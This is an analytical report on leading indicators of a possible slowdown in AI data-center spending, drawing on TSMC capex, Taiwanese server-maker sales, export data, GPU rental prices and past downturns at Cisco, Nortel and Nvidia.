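TSMC's capex is a better indicator of expected demand than its sales, because the company loses money if it builds too much. A new factory takes two to three years to build and costs almost as much to own when idle as when full. In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend US$52–56 billion that year. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that CEO C.C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about the spending and that overbuilding would be a disaster. By October, the plan was US$60–64 billion, about 50% more than the US$41 billion TSMC spent in 2025.

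The forecast depends partly on what cloud companies say, but TSMC checks their claims. Wei spent months talking to TSMC's customers and to the companies that buy from them. TSMC has also sent staff to inspect data center construction and power supplies in the United States.

TSMC's past forecasts were too low. Its capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies started to spend heavily after ChatGPT's release. Stratechery argues that this caution has slowed the buildout. Factories that TSMC decided not to start in those years would have been producing chips by about 2026, when cloud companies said they could not get enough.

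The timing fits, but the argument is stronger for 2026 than for earlier years. Packaging and then memory limited AI chip output in 2024 and most of 2025, so extra wafers would have sat unused. TSMC has also made up some of the shortfall by converting 5nm equipment to 3nm. Cloud executives' statements show that demand exceeded supply, but not by how much or how much of the gap TSMC could have closed.

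This record makes increases in TSMC's capex more informative than flat years. A cautious company that raises its spending by half probably has good reason to expect demand. But anyone who treated the declines of 2023 and 2024 as a warning would have predicted a slowdown just before AI spending rose sharply.

TSMC's capex also reflects expected demand further ahead than most other indicators do. Wei said the spending planned for 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, and was meant for 2028 and 2029. A cut in 2027 would therefore show doubts about demand near the end of the decade, and chip output could keep growing for two years after the cut.

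TSMC declined in October to give a capex figure for 2027. 张 gives an average analyst estimate of US$75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at US$85 billion and UBS at US$90 billion. The UBS figure would be a 45% increase, which is hard to reconcile with the bank's July forecast that hyperscaler spending would grow by only 6% in 2028. UBS may have become more optimistic since July, or it may expect TSMC to be catching up with demand it could not meet before. TSMC usually announces its capex plan in mid-January, about two weeks before the hyperscalers report.

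### Taiwanese server makers

Companies such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron assemble the chips into servers. Like TSMC, they must report each month's sales by the 10th of the following month, and the figures include their factories abroad. If server makers slowed down while chip makers kept growing, chips might be piling up unused.

Culpium, a newsletter about Taiwan's technology industry, combines these reports in an index called CASCI. *Introducing the World's Most Powerful AI-Buildout Tracking Tool* describes an index of about three dozen companies, chosen from more than 1,000 that report monthly. Culpium sorts them into upstream companies (such as chip makers), midstream parts makers, downstream server assemblers, and builders of factories and equipment. The index smooths the monthly figures and is weighted so that TSMC and Hon Hai don't dominate. It leaves out memory makers,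 which are mostly Korean, but the assemblers' sales include memory they buy and resell.

In June 2026, the index rose for the tenth month in a row, to 140.9, but growth in the server tier slowed for a second month, to its weakest in at least six months, even after allowing for seasonal effects. Culpium's *AI Server Makers are Under Strain, CASCI Data Shows* (2026) warned that inventory might start to pile up and contrasted the server slowdown with TSMC's June growth of 58% in US dollars. The contrast was partly misleading because TSMC's growth was measured against a weak June 2025, but growth was also accelerating at other chip and component suppliers.

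Server sales also became a less reliable measure of output because some cloud companies had started to buy parts themselves and send them to the assembler, an arrangement called consignment. Suppose an assembler sells a server for $100, including $80 of parts. If the customer supplies $50 of those parts, the assembler's sales fall to $50, although it has built the same server and may earn the same profit. Culpium judged that consignment explained only part of the slowdown. An analyst could check this by comparing an assembler's gross profit in dollars with its sales, though companies report profit only quarterly.

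The index recovered in July, so anyone who had treated June as the start of a decline would have had to reverse that view a month later. Culpium's *AI Server Growth Rebounds After Months of Weakness, CASCI Data Shows* (2026) put the July index at a record 145.3, after its largest rise in six months, and reported that shortages of parts other than memory were holding back sales. Such shortages may also have delayed some servers in the spring, in which case the slowdown came from supply.

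Individual companies also grew quickly in July, but at very different rates. Custer Consulting's *The New Substrate* lists growth of 131% at Quanta, 66% at Inventec and 61% at Wistron. Quanta's notebook shipments fell 38% from the previous month, so its total sales growth probably understated its growth in servers. More expensive memory had the opposite effect, because it raised the price of each server and therefore the assemblers' sales.

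October was stronger still, with Hon Hai's sales reaching a record NT$1.3 trillion and the combined sales of Taiwan's 150 largest listed companies up 54% from a year earlier, according to The Hill Ledger's *Hon Hai and TSMC post record monthly revenue* (2026). Hon Hai also assembles iPhones, so part of its record came from seasonal phone demand. Still, these figures show no sign that chips were piling up before they reached the server makers.

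### Equipment orders and export data

Chipmakers order equipment long before they use it to produce wafers, so equipment orders should fall before wafer output does. Equipment revenue is a poorer early indicator because suppliers often record it only when they deliver a machine or complete a stage of a contract.

CASCI's tier for equipment and construction shows how erratic such sales are. Culpium's *CASCI Composite Shows AI Chip Strength as Mid-Stream Output Slows* described the tier as "weakening significantly" in April 2026. A month later, Culpium's *CASCI Data Points to Massive AI Capacity Ramp* reported growth unlike anything Culpium had seen before. In June, growth slowed again. TSMC raised its capex plan during 2026, so April's weakness probably reflected when projects finished. Three to six months of falling equipment sales would be more worrying, as would a drop in orders at large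 foreign suppliers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. In October, TSMC still described equipment as scarce.

Export data cover more companies than CASCI and fill its largest gap. South Korea is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, so its chip exports include much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The country also publishes partial figures before each month ends, so they arrive even sooner than TSMC's. But the value of these exports, like capital spending, can rise just because memory costs more.

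Taiwan's exports, which include finished servers as well as chips, reached US$96.8 billion in October. They exclude chips TSMC makes in Arizona and servers Taiwanese companies build in the United States. If more production moved abroad, exports could slow while the same companies' sales kept growing.

Oxford Economics, a research firm, adds up the monthly chip exports of several Asian economies in its Asia Chip Export Index. A combined index is less sensitive to production moving from one Asian country to another, but it can count the same part twice. If Korea exports $3,000 of memory to Taiwan, and TSMC packages it into a chip that Taiwan exports for $10,000, the two countries report $13,000 of exports for a $10,000 chip. Growth rates are still usable as long as parts keep moving through the same countries. Exports are most useful as a check on company sales. If Korean memory exports, TSMC's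 sales and server makers' sales all slowed within a few months of each other, a currency swing or a phone launch would be an unlikely explanation.

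## How past slowdowns and false alarms showed up

AI spending has not yet had a downturn, but suppliers of chips and network equipment have had three since 2000. Their records show which signals came early and how executives explained them. Here, a signal's lead is the time between the signal and when outsiders first learned of a clear fall in sales or spending.

### Telecom equipment, 2000–01

Cisco made most of the world's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, and its sales grew 55% in the year to July 2000. Its main problem that year was supply, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported in May that its chief executive, John Chambers, was struggling to get enough parts. By late 2000 Cisco was quoting delivery times of 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001). It stocked up on scarce parts and signed longer purchase commitments with suppliers.

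Share prices fell first. US communications equipment shares peaked in March 2000, according to the Dallas Fed, and had fallen 86% by September 2001. Share prices have also given false alarms. AI shares dropped in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed it could build a capable model cheaply, but AI spending kept rising.

The first sign in a supplier's accounts came on October 24, 2000, when Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, reported revenue growth of 42%, less than investors expected (CNNfn, *Nortel sparks sell-off*, 2000). Its sales of optical equipment had fallen from the previous quarter, after growing more than 20% a quarter. Nortel's shares lost 29% the next day. A Merrill Lynch analyst called the drop an "unusual temporary event" and recommended buying (CNN Money, 2000). Nortel still expected to grow by 30% to 35% in 2001 (*Nortel Confirms Guidance for 2000, 2001*, 2000).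 In February 2001, it cut its profit forecast for the year by two-thirds (Los Angeles Times, *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook*, 2001).

Cisco remained confident for longer. On December 4, Cisco (2000) announced that bookings had grown more than 50% in every region. That growth was from August to October. In December, its orders "fell off a cliff", according to an analyst quoted in CRN's *Networking Stocks Rise And Fall On Chambers' Remarks*. Outsiders got only hints until late January, when CEO John Chambers said that customers had had a very tough two months and that the slowdown might be a "two-quarter phenomenon" (Los Angeles Times' *Cisco Says U.S. Economy Hurt Sales*, 2001).

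The sales figures, from Cisco (2001), barely hinted at what was coming:

| Quarter ending | Sales | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | $6.52bn | 14% | 66% |
| January 2001 | $6.75bn | 4% | 55% |
| April 2001 | $4.73bn | –30% | –4% |
| July 2001 | $4.30bn | –9% | –25% |

Someone who followed only year-over-year sales would have seen 55% growth in February and a decline in May. The crash did not appear in the annual figures, because sales for the financial year to July 2001 rose 18%.

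When Cisco published its January results, it forecast that sales in the next quarter would be flat or fall by up to 5%, but they fell by 30%. Computerworld's *Cisco misses earnings forecast* (2001) listed shorter delivery times as good news, because customers waited four to five weeks for some products instead of eight to twelve. In hindsight, the waits were probably shorter partly because orders had fallen sharply.

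Cisco's quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 27, 2001* (2001), contained a better warning. Inventory had more than doubled in six months, while quarterly cost of sales had risen by 25%. Cisco acknowledged in the filing that it held more inventory than its sales forecasts called for and might have to write some of it off. It submitted the filing in March, about a month before it announced the write-off.

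Cisco's inventory of finished goods grew by only 23%, in line with sales, but its raw materials rose from $145 million to $941 million. Cisco had also given suppliers $645 million to finance inventory, up from $25 million. A buildup of finished chips would be a warning at Nvidia, but a buildup of raw materials could be one too, because Cisco's trouble began with parts. Nvidia's total inventory looks healthier than Cisco's did, since it grew roughly in line with sales in the six months to July 2026.

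On April 16, 2001, Cisco warned of a 30% fall in sales and a $2.5 billion write-off, according to *Cisco Warning Sobers Street*. The final charge was $2.25 billion, equal to 87% of the previous quarter's cost of sales. A charge of the same proportion at Nvidia would be about $25 billion, roughly a third of its latest quarterly operating profit. Cisco had set aside $329 million for one group of commitments, which it renegotiated and settled for about $200 million.

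Double ordering seems to have made the fall steeper. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001), former Cisco manager Ian Bell described customers who, to get products on time, ordered two or three times what they needed. "When those orders stopped, they stopped hard," Bell said. Bell left Cisco in 1999, so his account is better evidence of how customers behaved in a shortage than of how many orders were duplicates in 2000.

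Cisco's quarterly sales fell by 36% between January and July 2001, while telecom investment in wealthy countries fell by 16%, from about $230 billion in 2000 to $194 billion in 2001, according to Caslon, an Australian consultancy. The figures cover different markets and periods, but Cisco's larger drop is what one would expect if suppliers' orders swing more than their customers' spending.

### The cloud spending pause of 2018–19

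Nvidia's data center sales reached $792 million in the quarter to October 2018, 58% more than a year earlier. They then fell for two quarters, to $634 million, before recovering to $968 million by January 2020.

Memory prices were the earliest signal, falling from the last quarter of 2018. They were hard to interpret because memory makers had added capacity and phone sales were weak too. On January 28, 2019, Nvidia cut its sales forecast for the quarter that had just ended from $2.7 billion to $2.2 billion. Gaming chips caused most of the shortfall, but Nvidia also reported that data center customers had become more cautious and that several deals had failed to close in the last month of the quarter.

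A week later, Alphabet told investors that its capex growth would slow considerably in 2019. Its capex fell from $7.1 billion in the last quarter of 2018 to $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2019, and Microsoft's cash purchases fell from $3.7 billion to $2.6 billion. Outsiders learned of both declines in late April, three months after Nvidia's warning. Nvidia's sales had started to fall while Alphabet was still reporting high capital spending, as the lag formula predicts.

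In May, Nvidia called the slowdown a pause and said it had little visibility into when it would end. This time the reassuring explanation was right. Data center sales began to recover that summer and rose about 2% for the whole financial year. Cisco's customers and Nvidia's had both stopped buying suddenly after a boom, and an outsider could not have known from the first quarter of lower sales which group would come back within a year.

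### The chip downturn of 2022–23

On July 14, 2022, TSMC warned that its customers held too many chips and would need several quarters to use them up. Its sales were still growing quickly at the time. They peaked at $20.2 billion in the third quarter and had fallen 22% by the second quarter of 2023.

TSMC reported the first small decline in January 2023, six months after its warning. Its sales for the last quarter of 2022 were a record in New Taiwan dollars, so someone following the monthly reports would have missed the start of the downturn.

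TSMC's capex plans changed before its sales did. In October 2022, the company cut that year's plan from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. *TSMC's Heroic Assumption* (Patel and Wong, 2023) reports that TSMC's wafer shipments fell from nearly 4 million in the third quarter of 2022 to 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2023. It estimates that the company's 7nm lines, which had been full during the pandemic, were running below 70% of capacity by early 2023.

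In 2023, equipment orders predicted TSMC's capital spending better than the company's own guidance did. In April, TSMC still planned to spend $32–36 billion for the year. ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, had just reported €3.75 billion of new orders against €6.75 billion of sales. Patel and Wong took this as a sign that TSMC's spending would drop, and expected it to be about $29 billion in 2024. TSMC spent about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024.

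But all these signals concerned phones and computers. On TSMC's April 2023 earnings call, C.C. Wei said a customer had called in the previous two days asking for a big increase in CoWoS capacity. Nvidia's data center sales more than doubled from one quarter to the next that summer. An analyst who used TSMC's total sales to forecast AI spending would have predicted a slump just as the boom began.

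Meta's capex cuts in the same period were misleading in another way. In October 2022, Meta planned to spend $34–39 billion in 2023. It lowered the top of that range in November, cut the forecast to $30–33 billion in February and cut it again in July. Capex fell clearly in the first quarter of 2023, but outsiders didn't learn this until late April, nearly three months after the February cut. Meta spent $28 billion that year, 12% less than in 2022.

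Meta's guidance was therefore an early indicator of its spending but a poor indicator of its interest in AI, because the company attributed the cuts to cheaper data center designs, fewer ordinary servers and late deliveries.

### Microsoft's cancelled leases

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled data center leases. The leases totaled "a couple of hundred megawatts", about two large data centers' worth, according to Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?*. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* reported that the bank thought Microsoft had too much capacity. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) added that Microsoft was moving some planned international spending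 to the United States.

On March 26, TD Cowen raised the total sharply, to as much as 2 gigawatts. DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025) describes a mixture of cancelled and postponed projects in the United States and Europe. JPMorgan's later forecast of $7 trillion for 151 gigawatts implies that 2 gigawatts would cost over $90 billion to build and equip, more than the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure that financial year.

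Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" construction in some places but would keep growing everywhere, and that the $80 billion plan was on track. Its capex slipped from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, which at first seemed to support the pessimists. Two quarters later it was $34.9 billion, and by 2026 Microsoft was signing new leases quickly and still lacked the capacity to meet demand.

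TD Cowen may well have been right about the leases, since Microsoft did not deny that it had changed its plans. But it was a mistake to infer that the industry was about to spend less. According to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, the March note itself reported that Google had taken over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some in the United States. When a buyer gives up capacity during a shortage, the first thing to check is whether a competitor takes it.

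### Futuriom's forecast of a 20–30% fall

In April 2025, the research firm Futuriom predicted that hyperscalers would cut capex by 20% to 30% in 2026. Jander (2025), in *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026*, based the prediction on the ratio of capex to revenue at Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The ratio was about to pass 22% in 2025, compared with 11% to 16% over the previous four years. If it returned to its historical average, capex could fall by as much as 27%.

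A drop in capex from 22% to 16% of revenue is a 27% fall only if revenue stays flat. If revenue grew by 15%, capex would fall by 16%. With the same revenue growth, a return to the middle of the old range would mean a cut of about 29%. The size of the fall depends heavily on which average one picks, and the forecast gives no reason why companies should return to any of them in 2026.

The four largest US spenders did not cut capex by 20% to 30% in 2026. In October 2026, they planned to spend about $730 billion for the year, nearly 80% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025 by their own definitions. A cut of 20% to 30% would have left them at $290–330 billion, less than half of the planned amount. Futuriom's group also includes Alibaba, which spends too little to change the result.

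Jander wrote that companies would need time to make use of what they had built. The concern was reasonable because cloud companies had paused their buildouts in 2019 after a boom. But a high ratio of capex to revenue only shows that spending is unusually high relative to revenue, and it can stay that way for years while customers want more capacity and investors will pay for it.

### Which way forecasters have erred

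Forecasts of AI more broadly have also tended to be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that level by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual run rate was around $65 billion.

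Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, and were too low. Futuriom assumed a complete return to the old level, and its forecast was further off.

Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI labs' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, with one large underestimate. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth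 in compute.

Most of these forecasts concern AI's abilities or revenue, so they provide little direct evidence about chip orders. They also come from a boom, when cautious forecasts are bound to look too low. Forecasters at Nortel and Cisco were too optimistic when demand fell. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) concluded in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that forecasts of the telecom market had been highly inaccurate. Todd's results are a reason to distrust predictions that AI spending will fall because it has grown unusually fast, but not a reason to ignore falling orders.

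### Forecast cuts in late 2026

It is too early to know whether the latest warnings are correct. In November, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) described analysts lowering their forecasts while companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years. Both can be true because the rental companies are describing current demand, while the analysts' largest cuts are for 2028 and later.

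On November 13, the research firm SemiAnalysis made one of the largest cuts, lowering its forecasts of spending on AI chips by 19% for 2027 and 41% for 2029 (456X Semi-AI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*). Spending would still rise from $627 billion to $796 billion between those years. The firm made the cuts mainly because it expects memory and Nvidia's chips to get cheaper, and it lowered its forecast for the amount of silicon much less. If it is right, the slowdown will be larger in dollars than in computing power. It had published its previous forecast only 11 days earlier, so it may soon revise this one too.

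Nvidia's supply commitments are another unresolved case. After they reached $95.2 billion in January 2026, the investor Michael Burry compared them to Cisco's before the dot-com crash, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia’s Purchase Commitments Akin To Cisco*. Nvidia's sales have risen strongly since, but its commitments have also quadrupled, so a sudden fall in demand would now cost it much more.

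### The indicators' track record

Lead times in the table run from the date of each signal to the first public news of a clear fall. For telecom, that news was Cisco's warning of April 16, 2001.

| Signal | Date | Lead in months | Outcome | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telecom equipment** | | | | |
| Equipment shares start to fall | March 2000 | 13 | Cisco's sales fell 30% in a quarter | Yes |
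| Nortel's optical sales fall | October 2000 | 6 | Same | Yes |
| Cisco's orders drop | December 2000 | 4 | Same | Hints from January |
| Cisco forecasts flat or slightly lower sales | February 2001 | 2 | Right direction, much too mild | Yes |
| Cisco reports doubled inventory | March 2001 | 1 | $2.25bn charge | Yes |
| **Cloud pause** | | | | |
| Memory prices start to fall | Late 2018 | About 6 | Alphabet's and Microsoft's capex fell by about a third in a quarter | Yes |
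| Nvidia cuts its sales forecast | January 2019 | 3 | Same | Yes |
| **Chip downturn** | | | | |
| TSMC warns of excess stock | July 2022 | 6 | TSMC's sales fell 22% from their peak | Yes |
| TSMC cuts its capex plan | October 2022 | 3 | Same | Yes |
| Meta cuts its capex forecast | February 2023 | 3 | Meta's capex fell 12% in 2023 | Yes |
| ASML reports weak orders | April 2023 | 3 | TSMC's quarterly capex fell through 2023 | Yes |
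| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Reports that Nvidia is cutting CoWoS-S orders | January 2025 | None | Nvidia's use of CoWoS more than doubled in 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft cancels leases | February 2025 | None | Its capex rose 63% in two quarters | Client note, in the press within days |
| Futuriom forecasts a 20–30% fall | April 2025 | None | Four companies plan a rise of nearly 80% | Yes |
| TSMC's slowest sales growth in 20 months | October 2025 | None | Growth was 60% a year later | Yes |
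| **Still open** | | | | |
| Burry compares Nvidia to Cisco | Early 2026 | Unknown | Nvidia's sales have risen so far | Yes |
| SemiAnalysis cuts its forecasts | November 2026 | Unknown | Most of the cut concerns 2028–30 | Partly, for subscribers |

Apart from share prices, the signals came one to six months ahead, roughly as expected from the stages of the AI supply chain. Most were public. In 2000, outsiders could read about the drop in Nortel's optical sales the same day, but they had to decide whether to believe the people who called it temporary.

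The genuine warnings mostly came from companies reporting on their own sales, inventory or plans, while the false alarms came from analysts' inferences, trade reports and a growth rate distorted by a strong month a year earlier. This difference may partly reflect which cases people remember. Companies' own figures can also mislead, as Microsoft's lower capex in early 2025 did.

### How much can three slowdowns prove?

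No published study appears to measure how far chip orders or foundry sales lead cloud companies' capex. The closest work is by Zarnowitz and Condon, who compared orders or budget approvals with spending in older US industries. A similar study of cloud companies would cover very few downturns, and some of the most useful series, such as CoWoS capacity estimates, go back only a few years.

Three slowdowns are too few to establish that an indicator works. A series that gives warning of only 37% of slowdowns would still turn down before all three about one time in 20. The problem gets worse when analysts search through many series. If ten unrelated series each had a 50% chance of turning down before any given slowdown, there would be a 74% chance that at least one turned down before all three by luck.

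Picking cases in hindsight also introduces bias. Once analysts know a slowdown occurred, they look for early signals and usually find some. Nobody keeps a full list of the times a supplier missed a forecast or a bank trimmed an estimate and no slowdown followed. The four false alarms in the table are the ones that made headlines, so the real number is certainly higher.

The most dramatic slowdown was in telecom, where companies accumulated over $1 trillion of debt worldwide and investment eventually halved, according to Noam (2006). McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, attributes telecom companies' surge in investment in 2000 to overly optimistic profit expectations. Unlike those companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large profits from older businesses. Neoclouds and AI labs are more like the telecom companies, because they depend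 on investors to keep paying for construction.

Supplier lending is a closer parallel, and it is larger now. Cisco had $475 million of outstanding loans to service providers at the end of 2000, about 7% of one quarter's sales. Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chips alone total $42 billion.

Cisco also had no customer that accounted for 10% of its sales, so its collapse required many companies to cut back at once. In AI, one hyperscaler's decision could change total demand for chips. Its competitors might take the chips it didn't want, as Google and Meta took data centers that Microsoft gave up. If all the hyperscalers wanted fewer chips, sales might still take longer to fall than Cisco's did, because AI chips take months to make and Nvidia still has unfilled orders. By early 2001, Cisco could deliver many products within weeks, so it had little backlog to work through.

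The cloud pause of 2019 is probably the better guide to how hyperscalers behave, since it involved some of the same companies. But they were then spending well within their cash flow and could resume whenever they wanted more servers. A pause that began in 2027 might last longer, because some of them would already have negative free cash flow and would also need investors to return before they could resume.

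## Combining the signals into a judgement

In early December 2026, TSMC's latest monthly sales were a record, OpenAI's run rate was flat, and rents for one of Nvidia's newest chips were about a quarter below their October peak. An analyst who picks among such signals as they arrive can support almost any conclusion. A fixed procedure makes that harder:

1. Choose one meaning of "slowdown" and a date by which it has to happen.
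2. Before new figures come out, write down which values would count as a warning.
3. Group signals that share a cause.
4. Check whether weak figures come from scarce supply, weak demand or late buildings.
5. State a probability and what would change it.

### Choosing the event and the thresholds

A checkable version of "Will the AI buildout slow down?" is whether Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together report less than $263 billion of capex for July to September 2027. That would mean growth of less than 25% from $210 billion a year earlier, compared with 84% in the latest quarter. The companies should report in late October 2027, and a cut in chip orders early that year would have just enough time to show up in these figures. Microsoft's accounting change was already in force in the third quarter of 2026, so it shouldn't distort the comparison.

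Cheaper memory alone could push spending below $263 billion, so someone forecasting AI capabilities might prefer a question about computing power.

Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad number or overreact to an ordinary one. 黃 calculates that TSMC's sales must average NT$569.9 billion in November and December to reach the top of its fourth-quarter forecast. By the same arithmetic, an average of about NT$538 billion would reach the bottom. An analyst could decide now to treat an average below NT$538 billion, adjusted for the exchange rate, as a warning and to ignore anything within the forecast range.

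### The scarcity test

Chip sales can stop growing because demand has levelled off or because suppliers have no more chips to sell. Prices and delivery times help distinguish the two, since buyers competing for scarce chips pay more and wait longer.

| Quantities | Prices and delivery times | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rising | Supply is the limit |
| Flat or falling | Falling | Demand is weakening |
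| Rising | Falling | Supply is catching up with demand |
| Rising | Rising | Demand is growing faster than supply |

Prices fall both when demand weakens and when supply catches up, so an analyst cannot tell the two apart from a price index alone. The analyst also needs a quantity, such as chips shipped or tokens processed. Even if supply is catching up, a slowdown can follow once buyers stop double ordering.

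### GPU rental prices

The most direct price for the test is the hourly rent of an AI chip, or GPU. Rents rose steeply in autumn 2026 and then dipped. The Chinese news report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives figures from Ornn, a company whose index uses completed deals. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives prices from a few days later, which may have been calculated by another method.

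| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour, about November 23 | Change from autumn peak | Rent per hour, November 28 | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.87 | –24% | $10.85 | –5.7% |
| B200 | $9.07 | –9% | $9.52 | 4.7% |
| H200 | $6.53 | –16% | | Up |

After its dip, the B200's rental price was still 48% higher than in late August, having lost less than a quarter of its autumn gain.

SemiAnalysis told clients on November 24 that SpaceX had cut rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, so small customers were no longer paying much more because chips were scarce. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those chips for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price.

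Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded that only deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He said tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and SpaceX's average price was rising. SpaceX has chips to rent out, so Musk has an interest in reporting rising prices, but his account is compatible with SemiAnalysis's because the price cuts it reported were for small clusters.

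Rental indices can differ widely even for the same chip. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to one such index, reports that in May Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and then crashed, while a competing index from Silicon Data rose gently. Both ended within a cent of each other, at about $2.63. An analyst who followed only Ornn's index might have reported a collapse in demand.

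Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contracts of three to six months earned about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, while five-year contracts earned $10–19 million. Short-term rents could therefore fall by half and still be above what long-term customers pay. If they did, a neocloud that relies on short contracts would lose income quickly, but one with five-year contracts might not lose any until it had to renew them.

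The investor Tunguz estimates that short-term prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more for long contracts than for immediate use because they were worried about getting chips later. If that premium disappeared, it would suggest that buyers expected the shortage to end.

S&P Global, a financial data company, began publishing its own daily prices for renting Nvidia chips in December. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) lists 16 prices, covering on-demand and interruptible rentals of four chips, each priced per hour and per million tokens of output. A common standard should help, but the series is too new to show what a normal month looks like.

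### How older chips complicate rents

An older chip's rental price should fall even when demand is strong, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar. If cost-effectiveness improves at its historical rate of 30% a year, an old chip's rental price has to drop by about 23% a year to stay competitive.

*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that Silicon Data's H100 rental index fell 23% in nine months, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Better chips alone would account for a drop of about 18%, which is most of the fall. Hyperscalers' capex kept growing fast, so the lower rents were a false warning of a slowdown.

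Rising rents for old chips are strong evidence of a shortage. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's chief executive says on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 all rose by 15% to 20% from January 2026. The A100 is two generations older than the B200.

The H200's price fell 16% in less than two weeks in November. The B300's price fell the most, even though it is the newest of these chips, so age does not explain the falls. Owners may have been cutting prices before Nvidia's next generation arrives in quantity in 2027, but the shortage had probably eased somewhat as well.

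### Late power and buildings

Spending can also slow because a data center has no electricity or the building is unfinished. Suppose a company plans to equip ten sites a quarter at $1 billion each. If three of the first quarter's sites slip by two quarters, it spends $7 billion, then $10 billion, then $13 billion. If demand falls by 30% instead, it spends $7 billion in all three quarters. First-quarter spending alone therefore can't distinguish a delay from a fall in demand.

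Chip rents and inventories can distinguish late buildings from weakening demand sooner. Chips pile up in warehouses in both cases, but rents for chips already running rise when buildings are late and fall when demand weakens.

*Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis study (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), forecasts that the world will add 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction at 40 campuses, all due in 2027, and hundreds of other sites are well advanced. Gerstner's figure therefore looks too low unless many sites are delayed. Some will be, since builders complain of absent workers and late equipment, and SemiAnalysis itself had warned of a delay at an Oracle site in New Mexico.

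But 50 gigawatts would be hard to fill with chips. At the roughly $46 billion per gigawatt that JPMorgan's forecast implies, that much capacity would cost about $2.3 trillion, far more than any of the forecasts for 2027 spending. Part of the cost falls in 2026, and some of the capacity is not for AI. Even so, some buildings would probably have to wait for chips, and Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and logic could become the main shortage in 2027–28. Late construction may still hold back individual companies, as Microsoft's delayed capacity shows, but it is less likely to cause an industry-wide slowdown in 2027.

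The latest evidence also makes late buildings a less likely explanation. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in November. US policy may have caused part of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, explains that new rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which should free chips for American customers. American labs would benefit, but Nvidia would lose some demand.

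### The cost of counting one cause several times

Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown has a 10% chance and that a certain kind of signal is three times as likely before a slowdown as at other times. The odds of a slowdown start at 1 to 9, and each independent signal of this kind multiplies them by three.

| Independent signals | Odds of a slowdown | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
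| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |

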